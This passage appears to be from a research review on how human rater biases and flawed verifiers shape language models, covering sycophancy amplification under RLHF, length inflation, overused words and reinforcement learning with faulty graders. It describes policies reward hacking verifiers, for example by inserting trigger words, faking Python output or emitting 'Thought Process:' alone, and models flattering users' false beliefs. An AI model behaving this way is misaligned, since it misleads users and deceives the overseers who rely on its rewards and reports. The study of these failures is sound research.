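As the responses' tone became more confident, the crowd workers reported fewer factual errors while the researchers found more. The cautious responses contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Each of the researchers' percentages is based on only 50 to 60 responses, so the differences among them are uncertain, but the gap between the researchers and the crowd workers is large for the authoritative responses.

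A separate group of workers rated overall quality, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the responses seemed. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness made responses seem better or better responses seemed more assertive. In their earlier experiment with ten types of error, refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. A single overall score can therefore hide factual errors that a specific question about accuracy might catch, although the table shows that workers often miss them even when asked.

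People also rely less on answers that express doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it was introduced with "I am certain it's", 64% of the time with "I believe it's" and never with "I am not confident, maybe it's". This is reasonable if the phrases reflect how likely the answer is to be right, but it also means that a hedged answer is often of no use to the person who receives it, which gives raters a motive to mark it down. Movva and colleagues' finding that uncertainty lowers the win rate in HH-RLHF fits this explanation, and they cite *Relying on the Unreliable* for evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

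### Favoured words and familiar text

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and raters may be part of the reason. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for words that a Llama model might have picked up from human feedback. They then imitated the feedback process by asking people to choose between versions of a text, and found that participants systematically preferred versions containing some of these words. They point out that raters and users may have different expectations of vocabulary.

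*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with less clear results, in which people chose between scientific abstracts with and without words that models overuse. Participants preferred the abstracts without these words in the items built around "delve", but slightly preferred the abstracts with them in the other items. This may be because "delve" had by then become a well-known sign of machine-written text. If so, raters' taste in words can change within a few years, and a preference dataset reflects their taste at the time it was made.

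A broader version of the idea is typicality bias, the tendency to prefer text that feels familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names it as a reason why models give less varied answers after training on human preferences. If raters favour the most typical of several equally good jokes, training will make the model more likely to produce that joke. The guide also recommends verbalized sampling, in which a user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. This can recover some variety without retraining. Its success suggests that the model can still produce less typical answers, but it doesn't show that raters caused the loss of variety.

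### Preferences that may track quality

Reasonable judgements can explain many of these findings. One Community Alignment annotator chose a cycling itinerary because the list format made the route easier to understand, which is a good reason to prefer a list. In HH-RLHF, the feature that lowered the win rate combines uncertainty with deflection, and raters should mark down a response that avoids an answerable question. Hosking and colleagues found that raters liked longer responses only until they became repetitive, so the raters seem to have valued useful detail more than length itself.

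Style can also be part of what people want from an answer. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for collecting votes on model responses, notes that stylistic bias is difficult to separate from genuine preference when users can ask anything. More votes from the same people wouldn't separate the two, because they record only which response won.

The evidence that raters' preferences are mistaken is strongest where researchers had a standard other than the ratings. Hosking and colleagues checked the facts themselves, and Sharma and colleagues knew which response repeated a misconception. Movva and colleagues had no such check for most of their features, so a large effect on win rate shows that raters have a preference but not whether it is a mistake.

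A reward model can learn the wrong rule even when raters' preferences are sound. If most hedged answers in a dataset are unhelpful, raters will be right to reject them, but the model may learn to penalise all expressions of doubt. Movva and colleagues raise this possibility for HH-RLHF. More careful raters would not fix the problem, because it would lie in the responses they had to choose from.

### Where the habits come from

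Hosking and colleagues note that annotators look for shortcuts, and that tone and fluency are much easier to judge than facts. First impressions may also affect ratings. The researchers sometimes showed workers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. This made it irrelevant but no less factual, yet workers also marked it as containing more factual errors. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, because the workers rated the irrelevant response lower than the one shown with it over 97% of the time.

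Instructions and settings also affect ratings. Workers who had just checked a response for specific errors gave overall scores that correlated more closely with those errors than other workers' scores did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that raters' attitudes to agreement differ between datasets partly because they are given different roles. Chatbot Arena's users vote for what they personally like, HH-RLHF's workers imagine themselves in the user's place, and Community Alignment asks people from several countries about their values. *compar:IA* also warns that faster responses may seem more fluent or reliable.

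Raters can express preferences only about differences they see. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values. But PRISM's responses came from many models and differed mostly in tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to produce diverse values and differed more in content. This is partly why the two datasets show different preferences.

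Raters may have no settled preference on some questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They looked for annotators who had scored the same or similar material more than once. One PRISM annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, another gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. When an annotator rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

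In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that such inconsistency skews ratings in one direction, so it does not average out as random error mostly would. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that treating everyone's ratings equally biases the data toward permissiveness. They could not predict inconsistency from demographics, ideology or psychological traits, and they report that the problem persists among people who pass attention checks.

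The direction of this pattern may have a simpler explanation. On a scale that stops at 100, someone who answers at random about a very dangerous prompt can hardly rate it too high, so careless answers pull the average down. Annotators who rate nearly everything close to 100 will also look consistent. Either effect could produce the pattern without a shared leaning toward permissiveness, though the average ratings would still be too low. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better. They have not tested whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

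Working conditions are a more speculative cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. The strain could come from prompts about abuse or self-harm, or carry over from other work if the raters also moderate violent material. Raters who work for the same contractor under the same conditions might then shift their preferences in the same direction.

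In their model, if a share f of ratings comes from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of response by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. For illustration, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a response that would have won half its comparisons wins 53%, which raises its Bradley–Terry score by about 0.12 relative to its rival. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, with little from preference ranking. Their planned pilot would test whether they can reliably measure emotional style in three versions of a public model, but it could not link that style to the raters. Their central prediction is that raters' preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing it would require records of individual raters, which AI companies do not publish.

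## How a rater preference becomes model behaviour

A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model trained on their choices. A reward model can learn to score the preferred trait higher, and optimisation then makes high-scoring responses more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses both stages mathematically for agreement with a user's false belief. The same reasoning applies to any trait that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list.

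### From comparisons to scores

When a user states a false belief, some responses agree with it and others correct it. A mixed pair contains one response of each kind, and only these pairs show whether raters favour agreement. Let P(y₁ ≻ y₀) be the probability that raters choose the agreeing response y₁ over the correcting response y₀. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of this choice equal the difference between the two scores. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average of these log-odds over the responses that the starting model would write:

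B(x) = average over mixed pairs of log [P(y₁ ≻ y₀) / (1 − P(y₁ ≻ y₀))]

If raters choose agreement 62% of the time in every mixed pair, B is log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. B is zero if they have no preference and negative if they favour corrections.

Shapira and colleagues prove that B equals the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. The proof assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, and that the reward model is trained on unlimited comparisons and can represent any set of scores. In the example, a reward model that has learned the raters' preferences perfectly therefore scores agreeing responses 0.49 points higher on average.

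Raters can prefer responses that agree with the user, whichever side of an issue the user is on. A dataset with equal numbers of opposing opinions could therefore still teach a reward model to favour agreement.

Real choices may not fit any set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which B is 0.32, but the best-fitting scores are 0.07 lower on average for agreement. They also prove that this can't happen when the fit is close enough. For example, if B is 0.49 and every actual and fitted probability for the mixed pairs lies between 0.2 and 0.8, agreement is guaranteed a higher average score as long as the fitted probabilities are off by less than about 8 percentage points on average.

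### Why winning most comparisons is not enough

Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score, because a very one-sided loss has a large effect on the log-odds. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 65% of the time, which puts their score 0.62 above that of the corrections. The other 10% endorse something dangerous, and raters choose them only once in 1,000 comparisons, for a score of −6.91. Agreement wins 58.5% of all mixed comparisons, but its average score relative to corrections is

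0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × (−6.91) = −0.13

Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any overall win rate short of 100%.

### From scores to behaviour

In the second stage, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The exact solution to the trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by a weight that grows with its score:

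new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

Z is the average weight, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any trait g, it follows that

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance among the starting model's responses. A trait becomes more common when responses that have it tend to get larger weights. If a response either has the trait or lacks it, the result is simpler:

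new odds of the trait = starting odds × (average weight with the trait / average weight without it)

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, raters choose agreement in 62% of mixed pairs, and nothing else affects the scores. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by (0.62/0.38)^β.

| Optimisation strength β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Responses that agree |
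|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 53% |
| 4 | 7.1 | 75% |
| 8 | 50 | 96% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. The result also depends on how often the model agreed at the start. A model that started at 1% would reach about 7% at β = 4, and one that never agreed would not change.

When β is small, the weight is close to 1 + βr, so the average scores, and hence B, determine the direction of the change. As β grows, the highest scores matter more. In the example with dangerous responses, agreement has a lower average score than correction, so very weak optimisation makes it slightly rarer. At β = 1, ordinary agreeing responses have a weight of 1.86, compared with 1 for corrections and almost 0 for dangerous agreeing responses, and agreement rises from 30% to about 42%. Conversely, if a few corrections have exceptionally high scores, strong optimisation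 can reduce agreement even when weak optimisation increases it.

### Choosing the best of several responses

A reward model can also change behaviour without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the starting model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If U(y) is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than y, and there are no ties, this procedure multiplies the probability of y by N × U(y)^(N−1). The change in a trait is therefore

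change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

With N = 16, the top-scoring response becomes 16 times as likely, while one in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

If agreement is the only thing that affects the score, best-of-N picks an agreeing response whenever at least one sample agrees. A model that agrees 30% of the time would then agree in 51% of cases with two samples, 76% with four and 99.7% with 16. The result would be the same if raters had favoured agreement only 51% of the time, because best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response however small its lead. In practice, responses differ in many other ways that affect their scores, so a slight preference for agreement decides fewer selections.

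### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues checked how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the answer the model just gave. For each prompt, a language model was told to write 64 responses that support the user and 64 that are accurate and correct any mistake. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

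Each of the three reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so on most prompts they scored the correction higher.

The researchers next applied best-of-N to a different language model. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the others. Across all the prompts, this second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

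These results support the account of optimisation, but they are weaker evidence about raters. The same reward model both measured the preference for agreement and picked the best-of-N responses, so the main finding is that its preference carries over from one model's responses to another's. Shapira and colleagues did not measure B from raters' choices on these prompts. They also acknowledge that their instructions may have changed the style of the responses, and the reward models may have favoured an encouraging tone or greater length. Deployed systems often use much larger reward models.

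The theory describes an ideal case in which the reward model has unlimited data and optimisation reaches the exact solution. In practice, reward models learn from limited comparisons and training only approximates the solution, so the actual change could differ from the prediction.

### Raters who judge answers to their own prompts

Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent raters, but have not tested this.

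Evidence from existing datasets is mixed. Among Chatbot Arena's users, who vote on answers to their own questions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for the more agreeable response rose from 7.8 percentage points when little was at stake to 16.3 when the stakes were high. In HH-RLHF, whose workers only imagined being the user, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. But in Community Alignment, whose annotators also wrote their own prompts, it stayed close to zero at every level of stakes. The datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of rating answers to one's own questions.

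### The smallest correction to the reward

Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training produces, among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does. The solution is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief.

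The penalty multiplies the weight of those responses by e^(−βλ). To keep the odds of agreement at their starting value, it has to cancel the ratio of average weights:

e^(−βλ) × (average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of corrections) = 1

λ = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of corrections)

If the ratio is already below 1, no penalty is needed and λ is zero. In the 62% example, λ is 0.49 at every β, equal to the advantage that the raters gave to agreement. The model would still agree with 30% of false beliefs, as the starting model did, because the penalty only prevents an increase.

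Using the penalty requires a program that detects agreement with a false belief during training. Any such detector makes mistakes, and a policy under strong optimisation may learn to exploit them. The derivation also gives each prompt its own penalty, which would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts. They did not test the penalty.

### Sycophancy before preference training

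The theory explains how preference training can amplify sycophancy, but much of the sycophancy may be present before that training starts. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Two families used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the third used a variant of DPO. The table shows sycophancy scores in per cent before and after preference training.

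| Model | Abandons correct answers under pressure | Agrees with the user's opinions | Validates the user or avoids challenging them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In every case, a model trained only on demonstrations already scored at least 92% of what it would score after preference training.

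Raters may still have contributed indirectly. Other language models wrote a sizable portion of the demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues point out that those models had gone through preference training. They could not measure this influence. But demonstrations can teach sycophancy without any preference comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning five models on warmer conversations alone made them about 40% more likely to affirm users' incorrect beliefs.

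The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even models trained only to predict text moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and more so if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But most of them kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Later training made models much more likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged this way. In Tülu 3 this tendency was strongest after training on demonstrations, and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

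*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found an even earlier source of sycophancy in OLMo 3. The model's rate of yielding to users' opinions rose from 0.24 to 0.59 when its developers added data containing instructions, before they trained it on demonstrations or preferences.

An increase in sycophancy during preference training is not necessarily due to human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users' challenges more than doubled during DPO. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), most of the comparisons automatically treated a large Qwen model's response as preferred and a much smaller Qwen model's response as rejected. A language model used to check the responses for sycophancy found no clear pattern. Yet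 training on only the Qwen pairs made OLMo 3 more sycophantic than training on the full dataset did, while training on only the pairs judged by a GPT model produced less than half of the full dataset's effect. One hypothesis is that OLMo 3 learned the general differences between the two Qwen models, including a difference in sycophancy too subtle to see in individual responses.

### Longer answers

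Length is the best-documented case of amplification. For *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with reinforcement learning on three preference datasets. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped responses by length into 20-token bands (tokens are short pieces of text) and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

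| | WebGPT (human ratings) | Stack (upvotes) | RLCD (automatic labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, raters favoured the longer answer only slightly, but training more than doubled answer length, and length explained nearly all of the gain in reward. The gain depended less on length on Stack, perhaps partly because answers there were already close to the maximum length.

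Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. Language models judged the resulting models' answers against those from the models before reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, the length-only model won 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary training. On RLCD, it won 64%, against 63%. The judges may favour long answers, but this can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight responses from the WebGPT model before reinforcement learning gave even longer answers than length-only training, yet won only 48% of comparisons.

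The reward models had exaggerated raters' preference for longer responses before optimisation began. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 among responses to the same prompt. The models' predictions remained low in confidence for most training comparisons, and in the comparisons they learned easily, the preferred response was mostly the longer one. Their confident errors also usually favoured the longer response. Shapira and colleagues' theory leaves out this source of amplification because its ideal reward model reproduces raters' preferences exactly.

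Length is still a problem, although developers now control for it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that unfiltered preference data had a length bias, and that later reinforcement learning was more reliable when developers had limited length during DPO. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard reinforcement learning method doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward adjusted for length, the average was 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra text was unnecessary.

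*One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs of overcorrection in some newer reward models whose training was designed to remove length bias. But training on human ratings can still make answers longer. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that DPO had this effect on MultiPref, a human-annotated dataset. A method designed to handle disagreement between groups of annotators made no difference, because the annotators shared the preference for length.

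### Overused words

The evidence that preference training causes models to overuse certain words is less direct. Juzek and Ward had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. One had only been trained to predict text, and the other had also been through instruction tuning and DPO. The tuned version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the untuned version, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with less than once.

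In the experiment, participants from countries where AI companies often recruit raters chose the abstract with more of the second model's favoured words 52.4% of the time. They chose it 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced" and 46.6% of the time when it did.

Under the optimisation formula, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of a trait by only 1.1 at β = 1. A preference that weak would produce the 29-fold increase in "underscore" only at a β of about 35. The comparison is rough because the abstracts differed in many words at once, but it suggests that the increase required very strong optimisation, a training process that exaggerated the raters' preference, or some other cause.

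Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, but the two Llama versions also differed in instruction tuning, and nobody trained a model on the participants' choices. A more direct test would count the words immediately before and after preference training, in models whose developers released both versions.

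## Consistent reward errors in reinforcement learning

A wrong label in a fixed dataset affects every model trained on it. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores responses that the policy generates, so a consistent grading error matters only if the policy generates a response that triggers it. When the error is an undeserved reward, training makes such responses more common, and the grader then errs more often.

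### How a policy learns from a verifier

The clearest experiments use verifiers, which are programs or models that mark an output right or wrong. A verifier for maths problems may compare the final answer with an answer key, and one for programming may run the code on a set of tests. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In its most common form, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm calculates

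advantage = (reward − average reward for the prompt) / standard deviation of those rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

A verifier can reject a correct response (a false negative) or accept an incorrect one (a false positive). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that rejects 12/36 because the answer key lists 1/3. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites language models that approved a response that was only a colon.

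The answer key can also be wrong. Suppose it says 17 when the correct answer is 12. If the policy never answers 17, all its attempts are marked wrong and it learns nothing from the problem. If it sometimes answers 17, training reinforces the mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of label inactive and the second active. Inactive labels still lower performance. A small Qwen model trained on 800 maths problems averaged 44.5% on six benchmarks when 10% of the labels were inactive, and 36.1% when half were.

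### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed verifiers that err at random. A correct response earns a reward with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, and an incorrect one with a probability equal to the false-positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If J is positive, correct responses have the higher average advantage and the policy improves. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. When both error rates equal ρ, J is 1 − 2ρ, the same factor that determines whether random flips reverse a classifier's decisions. In Rad and colleagues' theory, random errors change only the speed of learning as long as J is positive, so a policy with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy as it would without errors. Their experiments with a small Qwen model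 on Python problems showed the predicted switch from improvement to decline at J = 0.

Policies can tolerate many random errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths and reversed all the rewards for a random 40% of questions. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. When they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions, which makes J zero, training failed.

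Lv and colleagues suspect that responses with wrong answers often contain reasoning worth reinforcing. They tested this by rewarding only stock phrases such as "First I need to", whether or not the answer was right. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer.

Other results are less reassuring. Gupta and Joshi report that a Llama model in Lv and colleagues' experiments collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) found that when training also penalises drift from the starting model, random errors lower the level at which the policy settles. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that the accuracy gap for small Qwen models on school maths persisted despite much more computation.

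The effect of reward errors also depends on how they are grouped. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) kept a Qwen model's performance on programming problems within about one percentage point of clean training when errors affected whole groups of responses, up to 20% of them. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing 10% of individual rewards in the same study lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

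### Planting systematic errors in a verifier

A policy can learn to trigger or avoid a reward error only if the error follows a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo 3 7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could check every answer exactly, so they knew the policy's true accuracy even when the verifier was wrong. They introduced one error pattern at a time, trained for 500 steps, and tested the models on 500 new sums.

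| Verifier during training | Qwen: correct answers | OLMo: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Always correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
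| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Consistent false negatives had a similar effect. The policy stopped using the formula marker because correct answers without it earned rewards, and the verifier then scored its answers accurately.

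Qwen and OLMo both learned the sums even when the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, though after a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that stopped the language detector from recognising the response as English. The policy needs some way round the error, however. If a verifier rejected every answer in a subject, the policy could learn nothing about that subject.

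Consistent false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the policy soon learned to give answers that were just close enough to pass, and by about step 50 almost every response earned a reward. The advantages were then all near zero, so further updates did little to make the policy more accurate.

The initial error rate was a poor predictor of later errors because few early responses contained "python". The false-positive rate therefore started low and J started close to 1, which should have meant fast learning. The false-positive rate rose only as the policy learned to use the word.

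The results held over three repeated runs and with two other training algorithms, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same broad pattern. But the experiments used simple arithmetic and errors the researchers chose, whereas a real verifier may have several interacting faults.

### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

A policy could have added either word to an otherwise normal solution. With "Certainly" it did roughly that, opening with the word and then working through the sum correctly. With "python" it instead learned to write something resembling Python code, invent an output for it, and give that number as its answer.

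Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing a trigger would receive from a correct verifier:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over responses y that contain trigger t

Here A* is the advantage calculated from correct rewards. For example, if two of four responses are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1. A phrase found in the two correct responses and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A positive value means responses with the phrase tend to be better than average.

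The researchers then trained 51 OLMo models, each with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these models illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of initial responses | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
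| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually stalled learning, because the policy learned them along with correct methods until every response earned a reward. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how often the policy wrote the phrase. It wrote "reason step by" often enough for the false rewards to dominate training, and ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. It wrote "let me verify" less often, and the phrase disappeared as the policy learned to answer correctly.

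The harm a faulty verifier does therefore depends on the policy being trained. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned almost as well as with a correct verifier. But the same model collapsed at most settings when the verifier accepted approximate answers, an error that had only stalled the other models.

The consistency of the error also mattered. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but the policy no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error at all. By analogy, a habit that all graders share may be far more dangerous than one that half of them have.

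### One-sided errors and occasional correct rewards

A verifier that accepts approximate answers treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Egashira and colleagues removed half of the accepted range, so that the verifier accepted the correct answer and slight errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. This verifier made fewer errors at the start than the original but produced worse policies, especially with OLMo, probably because its rewards pushed the policy's estimates in one direction.

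The researchers also tried using a correct verifier for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to turn most of the stalls into delays. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they had to use it for every second step.

In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so the advantages on the steps it scored were all zero and the policy learned only from the steps with correct rewards. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a recovery and miss that the policy still had the habit.

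### Faults in real verifiers

Policies also learn to exploit reward errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which generic openings could fool a language-model judge, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another, training collapsed in five of ten runs on maths problems, mostly because the judge accepted empty responses.

A verifier can also make consistent errors that the policy never exploits. In a third experiment, incomplete tests accepted some wrong Python programs. This raised the training reward but did not affect accuracy on new problems. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps.

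Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models used as checkers mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones, although its rejections were nearly always right. The paper argues that training should rely more on such rejections than on acceptances.

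False negatives in real verifiers can lower final accuracy as well as delay learning. *TinyV* used a small language model to recheck answers that a rule had rejected, and Gupta and Joshi report that this raised final accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%.

### Wrong answers that the policy already favours

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) most directly challenges the optimistic results. Earlier research had reported that a Qwen maths model learned almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset and removed 16.4% of it, mainly because the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original check had missed correct answers written in a different form.

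Training on the remaining wrong answers left the model 9.0 percentage points less accurate on MATH-500 than training on correct ones. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the required format. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

These answers were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could easily produce them again. During training it earned an average reward 149% higher than it did with correct answers, and its responses became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. One of Cai and colleagues' corrections for random verifier errors did not reliably help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rate.

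They found a similar loss with human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Training five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training them on the corrected ones. The comparison measures the total effect of the annotators' errors, but not how much of it came from errors that recurred.

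*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reached a different result for some models. It replaced correct answers with each model's most common wrong answer, and Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. The study relied on a verifier to decide which answers were wrong, so some answers it marked wrong may have been correct, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang rechecked.

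Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these findings by distinguishing between types of error. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang rewarded particular mistakes that the model already tended to make. This distinction also fits Egashira and colleagues' results, but the evidence comes from a narrow range of models: 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Some Qwen models may have been exposed to popular maths benchmarks before this training began.

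### Goblins in ChatGPT

A reward can also favour something its designers never considered. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find the cause until a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

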